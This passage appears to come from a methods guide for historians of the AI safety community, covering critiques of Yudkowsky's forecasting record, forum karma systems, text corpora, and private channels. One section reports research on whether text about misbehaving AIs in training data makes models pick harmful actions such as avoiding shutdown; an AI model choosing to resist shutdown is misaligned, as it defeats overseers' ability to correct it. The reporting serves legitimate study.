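One commenter compared the post to hiring an investigator to list every bad thing that a woman called Alice had ever done. Everybody has done some bad things, so the list is informative only if readers know how hard the investigator looked and how many bad things they should have expected. If the list is shorter than they expected, they should think better of Alice.

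Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, added that the method favors people who say little. Suppose one writer makes 1,000 public forecasts and gets 5% wrong, while another makes 20 and gets 30% wrong. A critic can find 50 mistakes by the first and only six by the second, although the first is far more accurate. Ngo thought nearly everyone without a mixed record had never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still take his ideas seriously.

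In reply, Garfinkel accepted that critics might draw up a similar list for other public thinkers. He rejected the comparison some had made between the nanotechnology forecast and a foolish school essay, because few people in their early twenties decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to prevent it. This is a good answer to the question of sincerity, since founding an institute shows commitment that a post does not, but it doesn't answer the objection about sampling.

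He also argued that cherry-picking, though normally bad, was fair when its target was already widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That may justify publishing Yudkowsky's failures, since readers had heard only about his successes, but they would still need a full record of both to work out how often Yudkowsky was right.

Garfinkel also agreed that he had not given enough support to his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He would have made it clearer that his complaint about sudden progress was about how confidently the early arguments were stated. After reading a more favorable interpretation of the coherence arguments, he thought he might remove that example. He still believed that people should discuss thinkers' records in public, and that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias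 toward dramatic predictions.

#### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky did not have time to review the post before Garfinkel published it. A commenter quoted a satirical dialogue from December 2021 in which Yudkowsky had already discussed his early forecasts. In the dialogue, a character based on Muehlhauser brings up a "certain teenaged futurist" who had made his own predictions about AI. A character named Eliezer would rather not use that failure as a lesson for others, because people who were wrong about something shouldn't assume that nobody else can do better. He explains to another character that in 1999 the futurist had predicted a self-improving AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. He also objects to judging someone in 1999 by later standards, because "almost nobody" was putting probabilities on such forecasts then.

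The dialogue does acknowledge the mistakes, so Garfinkel first stated his sixth example too strongly. When others pointed this out, he replied that he had been looking for an account of what Yudkowsky had learned and how he had applied it to his AI forecasts. The dialogue contains only a little of that. The defense about 1999 is also weaker than it sounds. A commenter pointed out that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific theories since 1990, and Yudkowsky's own plan included a probability just months later.

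Readers also disagreed about what one line in the dialogue showed about Yudkowsky's beliefs. The character Eliezer says the forerunners of effective altruism couldn't have known to use probabilities in 1999, because "I haven't told them to do that yet!" One commenter on Garfinkel's post thought this showed that Yudkowsky saw himself as directing other people, while another defended it as a roughly accurate claim about his influence. The line reads like a joke in a satire, and on its own it is poor evidence for either view.

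#### Which points survive

Yudkowsky's two early forecasts were wrong, and they remain part of his record despite a notice disowning the writings they come from. Bensinger, who disagreed with much of the post, accepted the nanotechnology date as evidence that Yudkowsky may expect technologies too soon. Bensinger also thought that expecting the Institute's first idea for building an AI to work had been very poor judgment.

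However, these two forecasts are not fully independent evidence. Yudkowsky made both within a few years of each other, when he was young and held one set of ideas about accelerating technology. As another commenter noted, they cannot show the pattern "at each stage of his career" that Garfinkel later described. The examples from 2008 onward would have to show that, and in 2022 people's opinions of those examples depended mostly on whether they already agreed with Yudkowsky about AI.

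The comparison with other people fails because Garfinkel did not examine anyone else's record in the same way. Other forecasts from the same time can change how even a single forecast is judged. One commenter on the post listed Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 for self-improving AI among his failures, while another counted it as a success because almost everyone else who considered the question in 1999 thought such an AI was far off or impossible.

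A fairer test would start with a complete list of Yudkowsky's forecasts from a fixed set of sources, compiled before anyone checks which came true. The same person would then compile a list in the same way for someone who wrote on the same mailing lists at the time, such as Hanson or More. Ngo and others who defended Yudkowsky already thought him overconfident because they had long known his work. They may be right, but six chosen examples can't establish it.

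## Using karma, votes and comments as evidence of reception

Readers of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum vote on posts and comments, and the total, called *karma*, appears beside each one. Karma is the quickest evidence of how readers received an idea, but the rules for counting votes have changed so often that a score of 50 in 2010 represents a different amount of approval from the same score in 2023.

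### How the scores are made

On the old LessWrong, every vote was worth one point, so a score was upvotes minus downvotes. LessWrong 2.0 gave more weight to established users' votes. In 2018 it added strong votes, which a user casts by holding the button down. The EA Forum adopted weighted and strong votes late that year.

A vote's weight depends on the karma the voter has earned from other people's votes. A normal vote is worth one point, or two from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. Strong votes vary much more in weight. An April 2025 copy of a LessWrong wiki page by jimrandomh and others lists these weights, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* has the same list.

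| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

According to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), LessWrong automatically gave each new post its author's strong vote and each new comment its author's normal vote. Under the weights above, a post by someone with 25,000 karma would start at 10 points before anyone else had read it, and a newcomer's would start at 1.

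The Alignment Forum shares its posts with LessWrong but keeps a separate score based on its members' votes. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, mostly researchers at a handful of organizations and their collaborators. According to *Welcome and FAQ*, the Alignment Forum displays only its own karma, so the same post can have a different score on each site. The Alignment Forum score, though lower, may be better evidence of what specialists thought.

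Since June 2022 LessWrong readers have also been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment, and the EA Forum added the same feature that August. Agreement votes do not change the author's karma or the order of the comments. LessWrong initially allowed them only on comments, not on posts. According to *Forum feature update*, the EA Forum later combined them with a set of icon reactions on new posts, so agreement figures from different years may not be comparable even within the EA Forum.

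Two smaller changes in how votes were counted can also mislead. Before February 2020, a normal vote on LessWrong could be worth three points. For years, a vote on a post in LessWrong's main section also added ten points to the author's total but only one to the post's score. The EA Forum used a similar multiplier for posts from before November 2018, then dropped it and recalculated people's totals. An author's total is therefore a poor guide to how many people had voted for them.

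### What goes into a score

Karma scores always partly reflect whether voters agreed. LessWrong's old guidelines asked people not to vote solely on whether they agreed with a conclusion, but allowed this for some proposals. The separate agreement vote has not removed the problem. In the comments on the EA Forum's announcement of that feature, one user could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Another replied that this comment was a good example, since they disagreed with it but thought it deserved an upvote for adding to the discussion. The first user answered that their own two votes would still match in the vast majority of cases.

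Votes also reflect the author's reputation and approval of the author's effort. In an early LessWrong thread about what Yudkowsky had achieved in AI, a user wrote that it was easy to collect karma by praising him without giving reasons, and admitted to having done it once or twice.

A post's subject affects how many people can judge it. Nearly every member of the EA Forum can have an opinion about the community, but few can assess a technical argument about AI. The Forum's staff recognized that posts with broad appeal get more votes, which keep them on the front page longer, where they get still more votes. A technical post with 40 points may have impressed a larger share of its competent readers than a 200-point post about community norms.

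Some people vote according to the total score they think a post should have. They don't upvote a good joke once it has a few points, or a post with some bad arguments if they don't want it to reach 100. Because they don't vote in these cases, the score can't be used to distinguish them from readers who were indifferent.

Votes can also be fraudulent. In 2018 a banned LessWrong user returned under new accounts and cast about 80 votes, many of them in a thread about whether to hide his comments. The software that should have reversed these votes had broken. A moderator repaired it and expected the scores to return to normal soon, so a snapshot from those days would show incorrect scores.

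### Scores from different years

Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias essays had no votes until they moved to LessWrong. Newcomers working through the Sequences then voted on them, at first with each vote worth one point and later under the weighted system. A post from 2023 received weighted votes from the start.

Suppose 40 members with 3,000 karma each upvote a post. In 2010 they would have given it 40 points. With the weights in the table, if ten vote strongly and the rest normally, they give it 10 × 7 + 30 × 2 = 130 points, more than three times the score from the same number of voters.

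LessWrong's developers planned in 2018 to apply the new vote weights to old votes, so that older posts would not look weak. A user was still suggesting this in *What past highly upvoted posts are overrated today*, a discussion from about 2020. Readers can check EA Forum posts by comparing points with votes, because comments from before the change often have equal numbers of each. AGB, a longtime user, had seen many older comments with "+13 karma and 13 total votes" but couldn't recall any newer ones like that.

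### Studies of voting on the forums

*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy in the EA Forum over time* (2021) is the most useful study. It uses data on up to 5,000 posts, nearly the whole forum from 2014 to March 2021, to calculate the average score for each month. The average rose for years, then leveled off for about the last two. The study then divides each post's score by the average for its month to measure how well it did against other posts from that month.

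On that measure, the best-received post on the forum was from 2014, and three from 2015 came eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. But most of the top 15 were from 2020 and 2021. The method may partly explain why. The forum had more than three times as many posts in 2020 as in 2018, and the author thought that both excellent and unremarkable posts had become more common. More unremarkable posts lower the monthly average, and dividing by a lower average gives the best posts higher scores. One commenter suggested measuring how many standard deviations a post was above the average, which would account for a wider spread of scores.

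AGB raised a more serious objection. Dividing by the month of publication assumes that the votes came in that month, but one of AGB's own posts, from 2015, showed otherwise. Later writers kept linking to it, and its score, which had stayed at around 10 points for most of its life, drifted up to 59 after the new voting system arrived. The study ranked it second among the 2015 posts on its list, although AGB was fairly sure that it had not attracted much attention at the time.

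The same study tried to measure controversy with a formula from Reddit, which raises the total number of votes to the power of downvotes divided by upvotes (or the reverse, if there are more downvotes). It found spikes in 2016 and 2018 and a decline afterwards. A commenter pointed out that the formula gives posts with no downvotes a score of zero as a special case. A post with 50 upvotes therefore jumps from 0 to 1.08 with one downvote, but reaches only 2.27 with ten. The spikes could largely reflect how many posts had a single downvote, so they are weak evidence that the forum became more or less quarrelsome.

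Said Achmiz's *History of LessWrong* (2018) plots posts and comments over the site's lifetime. A person with access to the site's statistics replied with graphs that included karma, but warned that its rise was "mostly just inflation caused by the new karma system". When another user charted karma per comment, the same person attributed the jump after the relaunch largely to self-votes and heavier vote weights, and suggested counting votes instead.

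*Revisiting the karma system* (Arepo, 2022) argued that weighted votes on the EA Forum push up recent scores and let a fairly small group decide which threads people see. A reply to *Weighted voting delenda est*, a similar criticism on LessWrong, was that people who had proved themselves ought to have more say, and that the system was a bet on the site's culture being healthy. On both accounts, a score today overrepresents the opinions of people who had already won the forum's approval.

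Retrospective reviews show how users judged posts with hindsight. Since its review of posts from 2018, LessWrong has asked established users each year to reassess older posts, and the EA Forum held a Decade Review of its first years. One EA Forum user compared the top 150 posts in the Decade Review with the top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma and found a correlation of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The exact figure means little, because any reviewed post outside the 371 got an arbitrary rank of 1,000. It still suggests that readers looking back valued many of the same posts as the original voters, but also many different ones.

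### A procedure for judging reception

1. Record the score, the number of votes, the site and the date of capture. On LessWrong, holding the pointer over a score has shown the number of votes since 2018. For a comment, note the agreement score separately. GreaterWrong displays it as a ratio of people and LessWrong as a weighted total, so a comment with "10:1" on one site can have 19 on the other.
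2. Rank the post among those from the same site and year, and give the number of posts as well as the rank. Tenth of 300 and tenth of 3,000 are different achievements. For a year in which the voting rules changed, use the month.
3. Compare snapshots, if there are any, to see when the votes arrived. A score that doubled five years later is evidence about the later readers.
4. Read the highest-scoring comments, then look for dissent further down. A comment with high karma and negative agreement is especially valuable, because readers thought an argument they rejected was worth hearing.
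5. Look for later posts that cite it, and for its result in a yearly review. Check what the citations say, since people also link to a post to attack it.

### Working through three real figures

The loss in the title of waitingforgodel's 2010 post about the basilisk ban, "How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours", could reflect as few as ten net downvotes or as many as a hundred. Under the old formula, each net downvote would have taken ten karma if it was on a post in the main section, but only one if it was on a comment. Adding up the scores on everything waitingforgodel wrote in those hours would settle the number. Until someone does, the figure shows only that waitingforgodel annoyed people in a dispute about AI risk, not how many.

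AGB's 2015 post shows why the third step matters. Its 59 points and high rank for its year make it look like a success with readers in 2015, but AGB's recollection of its earlier score points to the opposite conclusion. A snapshot from 2016 or 2017 would be better evidence than memory, and anyone relying on the post's popularity should look for one.

The LessWrong announcement of agreement voting, from 24 June 2022, is about the site, not AI, but the discussion under it makes it a good test of the method. A list of links in *Open Thread* (2022) lists it at 151 points. If each vote was worth one point, at least 151 people voted for it, but 16 people with ten-point strong votes could also have reached that score. Interpreting the score therefore requires the number of votes. Sorting that year's LessWrong posts by score would show the post's rank.

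The score suggests a warm reception, but much of the discussion was critical. Users called the new buttons cluttered, ugly or tiring. One frequent contributor, whose comment had +8 for karma and −9 for agreement, wrote that such numbers made them want to leave the site. Others then posted praise because they thought satisfied people rarely comment, and one guessed that more than 70% of users liked the feature. No survey supported that guess, but comments commonly underrepresent satisfied users, because upvoting takes a second and people who take the trouble to write often have a complaint.

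Later events help settle how the feature was received. The EA Forum adopted it within two months, and a LessWrong user returned to the thread to call it, in retrospect, a great addition. A fair summary would be that the feature was broadly popular but drew strong objections from a few active members. Neither the score nor the comments alone could have supported that conclusion.

### Whose reactions are missing

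Comments can at least show why people approved or objected. In the early thread about Yudkowsky's achievements, one user credited him with identifying the problem of friendly AI and its difficult parts. Another wrote that his unfinished programming language, Flare, had lowered their opinion of his technical skill. A score for the thread would not show that readers of his own site judged his ideas about AI separately from his ability to build one.

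Comment counts are as hard to compare across years as karma. In the discussion of Achmiz's graphs, a longtime user remembered having to write a program to keep up with hundreds of comments a day, and found it strange that posts on AI alignment now got so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory. More people were surely working on alignment by then, but some of them may have been discussing it elsewhere.

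Most readers neither vote nor comment. Page views would include these readers, but the EA Forum's public data did not contain view counts when a user asked for them in 2021, and someone with access to the counts warned that they were a bad guide to quality. Moderators also removed some comments, so a few reactions are missing from the threads.

People who had left a forum also had no part in the votes that its old posts collected afterwards. One user blamed the decline of the old LessWrong on the same banned member whose votes moderators were reversing in 2018. The user's claim that he had made the site so unpleasant that "everyone left" is an exaggeration, but any members who did leave are missing from the later scores.

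Critics often never joined LessWrong, so its karma scores don't reflect their opinions. A machine learning researcher who dismissed Yudkowsky after reading one of his old pages, for example, probably didn't downvote anything. To learn what such people thought, a historian has to look at their own blogs, reviews and conference talks.

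## Searching and counting in scraped copies of forums and blogs

To find out how often people discussed a subject, or when a word came into use, a historian needs thousands of posts that a program can search. Researchers and volunteers have built several such collections, each called a *corpus*, but mostly for purposes other than history.

### The main corpora

One of these corpora began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a research program. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, collected writing on AI alignment from the Alignment Forum, the preprint server arXiv and several smaller sources. They started from a bibliography made in early 2020 and added to it cautiously, to include as few irrelevant texts as possible.

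Volunteers at Stampy, the project behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, maintain the successor, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. It includes entire blogs, including gwern's and Yudkowsky's, but only "selected posts" from LessWrong and the EA Forum. Its list of sources doesn't include SL4, the Extropians list or Overcoming Bias, so the dataset is little use for the 1990s. The files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In August 2024 the newest files were nine months old.

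Anyone can also query LessWrong and the EA Forum directly through GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a server. A query can return the date, score, number of votes and number of comments for many posts at once. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how and warns that some requests are hard or impossible, such as finding every comment in which one user replied to another. Queries for lists of posts go through a preset "view" that filters and sorts the results. If the user doesn't choose one, the server applies a default, so it's worth checking what the default leaves out. With a saved copy of a forum's database, unlike a live query, another researcher can repeat the count on exactly the same data.

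The Extropians explorer is the most convenient corpus for the mailing lists. The LessWrong user beyarkay built it with the AI model Claude. It began with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. After Tymes pointed out the extropy-chat archive, beyarkay added messages from it and put the new total at 256,000 over 20 years. The two lists together span about 30 years, so either the 20-year figure is imprecise or some years are missing. Readers can browse by thread, author or keyword tag, and hover over old jargon for a definition. Each link in a message has a button that looks for an archived copy. According to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, regular updates are not guaranteed.

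| Corpus | Contents | How current |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment papers, forum posts and smaller sources | 2022 |
| StampyAI | 10,000 to 100,000 papers, posts, blog entries and transcripts | Late 2023, as of August 2024 |
| Forum interfaces | Posts and comments, with scores | Live |
| Extropians explorer | 256,000 messages from both lists | 2026, but possibly with gaps |

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer database labeled by a language model. Its author was working on adding forum and blog posts, starting from Stampy's corpus. If those posts are added, the database and the corpus will share many texts, so finding the same trend in both will be only weak confirmation of it.

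### How building a corpus can distort a count

The way documents are collected can create a false trend. When Kirchner and colleagues first charted alignment papers on arXiv, the number seemed to fall in recent years. They suspected that they had missed newer papers, so they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cited. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added every paper that scored above 75%, after which the chart showed a rapid rise instead. The program worked well on papers from unrelated sources, but it selected papers that resembled known alignment research, so it could still have missed work that used a new vocabulary.

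Cleaning removes menus, formatting codes and sometimes quotations. A program can delete quoted text by dropping every line that starts with ">", but this fails when an archived copy has lost its line breaks or the writer quoted without the mark. The explorer tidies up quotations for readers, but a count may still include them.

Duplicates are easy to miss. One member of Kirchner's team was halfway through scraping some other sources before noticing that the posts from those sources were already on the Alignment Forum. A program that removes only exact copies would keep both the LessWrong and Read the Sequences versions of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", because they differ in a few commas. A looser rule would catch them, but it might also delete a reply that is mostly quotation.

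Most corpora give each text a single date, usually the date of first publication. A count would therefore place Yudkowsky's 2024 note on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" and LessWrong's 2018 wording of the Sequences in the 2000s. If a word seems to appear surprisingly early, the first thing to check is whether someone later revised the page.

Machine-written posts are a newer problem. The EA Forum requires people to disclose their use of language models and makes low-quality posts less visible, but it acknowledges that such text is increasingly hard to detect. A phrase that language models often use could become more common in recent posts even if people's views haven't changed.

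#### Searching by meaning

Many corpora also include an *embedding* of each text, a long list of numbers that a language model calculates from the words. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A search that compares embeddings can find a message about keeping an AI locked up even if its author never used the phrase "AI box".

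Embeddings are less reliable for measuring change, because they also reflect style and topical vocabulary. *From Paperclips to Bombs* shows how this can affect a result. The study collected 901 LessWrong posts with the tags for AI risk and alignment, from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. After cleaning, 884 posts were left. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences about "abstract" risks, such as nanobots turning the Earth into paperclips, and 32 about "tangible" ones, such as criminals misusing a chatbot. Each post got a score for each kind of risk:

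score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32

Each post went into the category where it scored higher. For example, a post with a closest match of 0.6 and an average of 0.3 on tangible risks would score 0.51, and would count as tangible if its abstract score was lower.

The study found a statistically significant shift toward tangible risks after ChatGPT and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into camps. But one of the "tangible" examples mentions ChatGPT by name, which nobody could have done before the product existed, so some of the shift may come from new words rather than new concerns. Running the program again with all product names replaced by a neutral word would test this directly. The researchers also had three people classify a random sample of 40 posts, which is a useful but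 small check on the categories.

### What Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues reported rapid growth in alignment research between 2012 and 2022. A few people wrote a large share of it, and six researchers had more than 60 articles each.

To map the field, they calculated an embedding from each article's title and abstract and had a program sort the articles into five groups. They named the groups after skimming the articles:

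- Agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment.
- Alignment foundations, on basic concepts.
- Tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output.
- AI governance.
- Value alignment, on working out what people want.

The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, and its members published mainly on the Alignment Forum. Articles were spread more unevenly among its researchers than in any other group, and on the map it lay apart from the more applied work. The team concluded that foundational research was insular and poorly connected to the rest of the field.

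Incomplete collection had probably exaggerated the isolation, because the missing arXiv papers filled part of the gap between foundations and agent alignment when the team added them. The team also acknowledged that differences in formatting can separate papers from forum posts on the map, regardless of their subject.

The growth figures have a similar weakness. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, and someone probably chose its earlier posts because they still seemed important, while later posts went up as people wrote them. This would make the early years look emptier than they were. The analysis is good evidence of how the field looked in 2022, but little evidence of when people began to work on alignment. By 2012, the Extropians had been arguing about AI for well over a decade.

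### Counting "Friendly AI" and "AI alignment"

According to a note on LessWrong's wiki page *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" from around 2015. Yearly counts of the two terms could test this, but nobody seems to have published any. Such counts could easily go wrong. The note uses each term once, but a plain-text copy of the page that includes its edit history contains the note three times, with one old phrase run into its replacement, so a program would count four uses of "friendly AI" and three of "AI alignment".

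Inconsistent spelling also makes searching harder. In 2009 the wiki's editors argued about whether to write "unFriendly" with a capital in the middle, because "Friendly" was a technical term. People also wrote "FAI" and "uFAI". Searching only for the full phrase would miss people who used the term regularly, because they had the most reason to abbreviate it.

The meanings of terms also changed. An early version of the wiki page defined a Friendly AI as one with a positive effect on humanity. Another editor objected that this would include a machine that flipped a coin to decide whether to destroy the world, provided the coin landed the right way. A later version restricted the term to superintelligence. "AI alignment" now covers much more, including work on ordinary language models, so a rise in its use is partly due to its broader meaning.

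"Alignment" on its own is a worse search term because it has other meanings. A post on Language Log, a blog by linguists, discusses its use in *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a character's alignment is its moral outlook. The post also compares the number of search hits for "alignment" with the number for the common word "results", to allow for the growing number of texts. For 1970 to 1974, there were 19,000 hits for "alignment" and 200,000 for "results", a ratio of 10.5. If both counts had doubled in the next period, the ratio would have stayed the same, and the rise in "alignment" would have reflected only the larger number of texts.

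The figures below are invented to show what each correction does. The example forum has 40,000 posts and comments in 2010 and 60,000 in 2020.

| Step | "Friendly AI", 2010 | "Friendly AI", 2020 | "AI alignment", 2010 | "AI alignment", 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the exact phrase | 900 | 600 | 6 | 2,400 |
| Add abbreviations and variants | 1,800 | 700 | 6 | 2,600 |
| Remove quotations and duplicates | 1,200 | 500 | 5 | 1,900 |
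| Count texts that use the term, not each use | 500 | 200 | 4 | 950 |
| Remove other meanings and remarks about the old term | 480 | 90 | 0 | 900 |
| Divide by the total, per 1,000 texts | 12 | 1.5 | 0 | 15 |

Use of "Friendly AI" fell by a third in the raw count and by seven-eighths after the corrections. The fifth step has to be done partly by hand, because a program can't easily distinguish someone who uses "Friendly AI" from someone who explains that people used to say it. Reading a random sample of a few hundred texts from each year would be enough to estimate the share to remove.

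Most charts give a word's share of all words, as the historian Ben Schmidt pointed out in *Graphing and smoothing*. In *Isms and ists* (2010), he preferred the number of books per thousand that contain the word, because he thought it was better at tracking how far a concept had spread. One enthusiast who writes "FAI" fifty times in a post raises the term's share of all words a good deal but adds only one to the number of texts that contain it.

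The choice of total also affects the result. A user who looked at the charts in *History of LessWrong* thought that posts per day had held steady while comments per post slowly declined. Most comments are short and contain neither term, so in a combined total, fewer comments per post would make both terms seem to spread even if nobody's habits had changed. It's safer to count posts and comments separately. Posts about AI also multiplied on LessWrong from about April 2022, so dividing by those posts alone would better show which term people chose when writing about AI.

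Results from one kind of writing may not apply to another. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted keywords in 424 web articles and 180 publications by OpenAI. "Safety" and "risk" dominated the web articles, while "alignment" became prominent in the publications only recently. A historian with only OpenAI's papers would date the change in vocabulary later than the date given in LessWrong's wiki.

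### Forum posts as training data

Companies train large language models on enormous amounts of web text, including decades of argument about how AI might deceive or overpower people. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, suggested in TurnTrout (2025), *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, that a model could learn from such texts how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. StampyAI warns people who train models on its corpus that the LessWrong posts in it give too much weight to doom.

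At the time, most of the evidence came from training finished models further on a set of documents. A commenter on TurnTrout's post asked whether the effect would stay strong if such documents were scattered through the original training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran that kind of experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

Researchers trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text that mentioned AI, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the main training data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described misbehaving AIs for one version and well-behaved AIs for the other.

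They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether an effect would carry over to new situations.

| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
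|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The effects partly survived the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

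The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones hurt. A model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brought the model to chance. The rise also disappeared on the textbook questions. Filtering out text about AI had a clearer effect, but the filter removed science fiction and news along with forum posts, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference, if any, was due to LessWrong. The filtered model may also have known less about the situations in the questions.

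Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a specialized chip, so they couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

People were already arguing about this before these results appeared. One commenter on TurnTrout's post doubted that writers' self-censorship would make a difference, given the trillions of other tokens in the training data. Another expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warned about AI. Turner himself said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The experiment gives writers little reason to delete old posts, because adding good examples in only the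 last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The rates of harmful choices after the further training were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively.

### Allowing, marking and refusing use by AI companies

Writers on the forums disagree about whether they want models to learn from their posts. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposes using posts and comments to train research assistants, and suggests comments could teach a model to judge and improve its own ideas. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* takes the opposite side. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* offers no firm opinion, but suggests people might at least want the option of discussing AIs "out of their earshot".

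When that author checked, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum did not use their robots.txt files to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The author suggested letting writers block crawlers from individual posts rather than whole sites, because it would be a shame if models knew nothing on the sites. However, the digital rights group EFF notes that no bot is technically required to obey robots.txt.

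Mirrors make any block less effective, because a crawler that skips a post on LessWrong may find it on GreaterWrong. Blocking Common Crawl also removes one source of the pages that historians use in the Internet Archive.

Another method is to mark a page with a *canary*, a long random code that lets developers find the page in their training data and remove it. If a model can recite the code, the code was still in its training data. According to *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*, Claude and an early version of GPT-4 had learned the canary used in a well-known set of tests, but GPT-4o apparently had not.

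The canary also shows why a model's memory of an old post can't replace the post. The code was public and identical everywhere it appeared, yet models differed in whether they could repeat it. An email that one person sent to the Extropians in 1998 is much harder to reproduce. A model produces likely wording whether or not it has memorized the original, and it can't reliably identify which version of a revised essay its words came from. If asked for a line from "Staring into the Singularity", it might combine sentences from the 1996 and 2001 versions into a quotation that Yudkowsky never wrote.

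A model's failure to recall a post is equally weak evidence that the post never existed. Models are useful for suggesting leads, such as a title, a date or an unusual phrase, which a reader can then look for in the archives. Only text found there can be quoted, and the citation should be to the archived message.

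## Estimating what private channels have kept out of the record

The public record of AI safety has had gaps since its beginning. The Extropians list was private until 1996, and the restricted Singularitarian list of 1999 was even more private. Its members could argue "normally" about any Singularity topic too sensitive to discuss in public. Yudkowsky asked them not to discuss the ideas in semi-confidential posts even with friends, and promised to remove anyone who made such posts public. He recommended encrypted email for real trade secrets, so even a complete archive of the list would leave some things out.

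Part of Wei Dai's scattered work is also missing because he wrote it for decision-theory-workshop, a closed mailing list. Anyone who traces updateless decision theory through public posts alone will probably miss arguments that Dai and others had there.

### From closed lists to shared documents

Dai later noticed that discussion was moving into private drafts. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, which mentions the Alignment Forum and so dates from 2018 or later, he reported that drafts on AI safety often got ten times as many comments as a typical post on that forum. Some of the comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. If a draft got 100 comments and the finished post got ten, the public page would hold about 9% of the total. This is only a rough guide, because some of the comments corrected typos and Dai saw only the drafts he had access to.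 He had heard of a couple of important unpublished drafts by accident and got access by asking for an invitation.

Private assumptions could also differ from what others were writing in public. One LessWrong writer gained access to a small sample of documents by AI governance researchers, who all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in safety would be enough to make artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) both safe and competitive. By then, technical researchers were suggesting that even the largest feasible investment might not be enough.

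Companies used shared documents too. On 22 November 2015 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk a link to a draft of the lab's launch announcement on Quip, a collaborative document editor. The email is now public, but it doesn't include the draft's text, and it refers to a phone call that left no transcript.

Chat services have since made the record more uneven. In November 2021 MIRI began publishing some of the conversations Yudkowsky had held with other researchers on Discord. But employers control their own Slack archives, and Signal users can set their messages to delete automatically.

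### Testing the reasons people gave

Many who answered Dai said they could be more candid in private. One explained that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to comment at all. Dai himself found it harder to be candid in private, because he worried that he wouldn't be invited again if he made a dumb comment. A respondent who had stressed the safety of private spaces said this significantly changed their view. Private drafts therefore probably contain some people's franker opinions and leave out other people's.

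Another respondent wanted a place to make mistakes where nobody could take a screenshot, and mentioned harsh public criticism based on offhand remarks. Critics later used Yudkowsky's early forecasts against him, which suggests that this fear was reasonable.

Some people are silent because of a contract. Habryka, in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, wrote that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked at least some employees to promise not to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. He relied on private information he couldn't share, so readers can't check his claim about Anthropic from the post. But if a former employee of any lab never criticizes it, a historian should consider whether a contract explains the silence before concluding that the employee approved of the lab.

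### MIRI stops publishing by default

The fear of spreading dangerous ideas had its clearest effect at MIRI. In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

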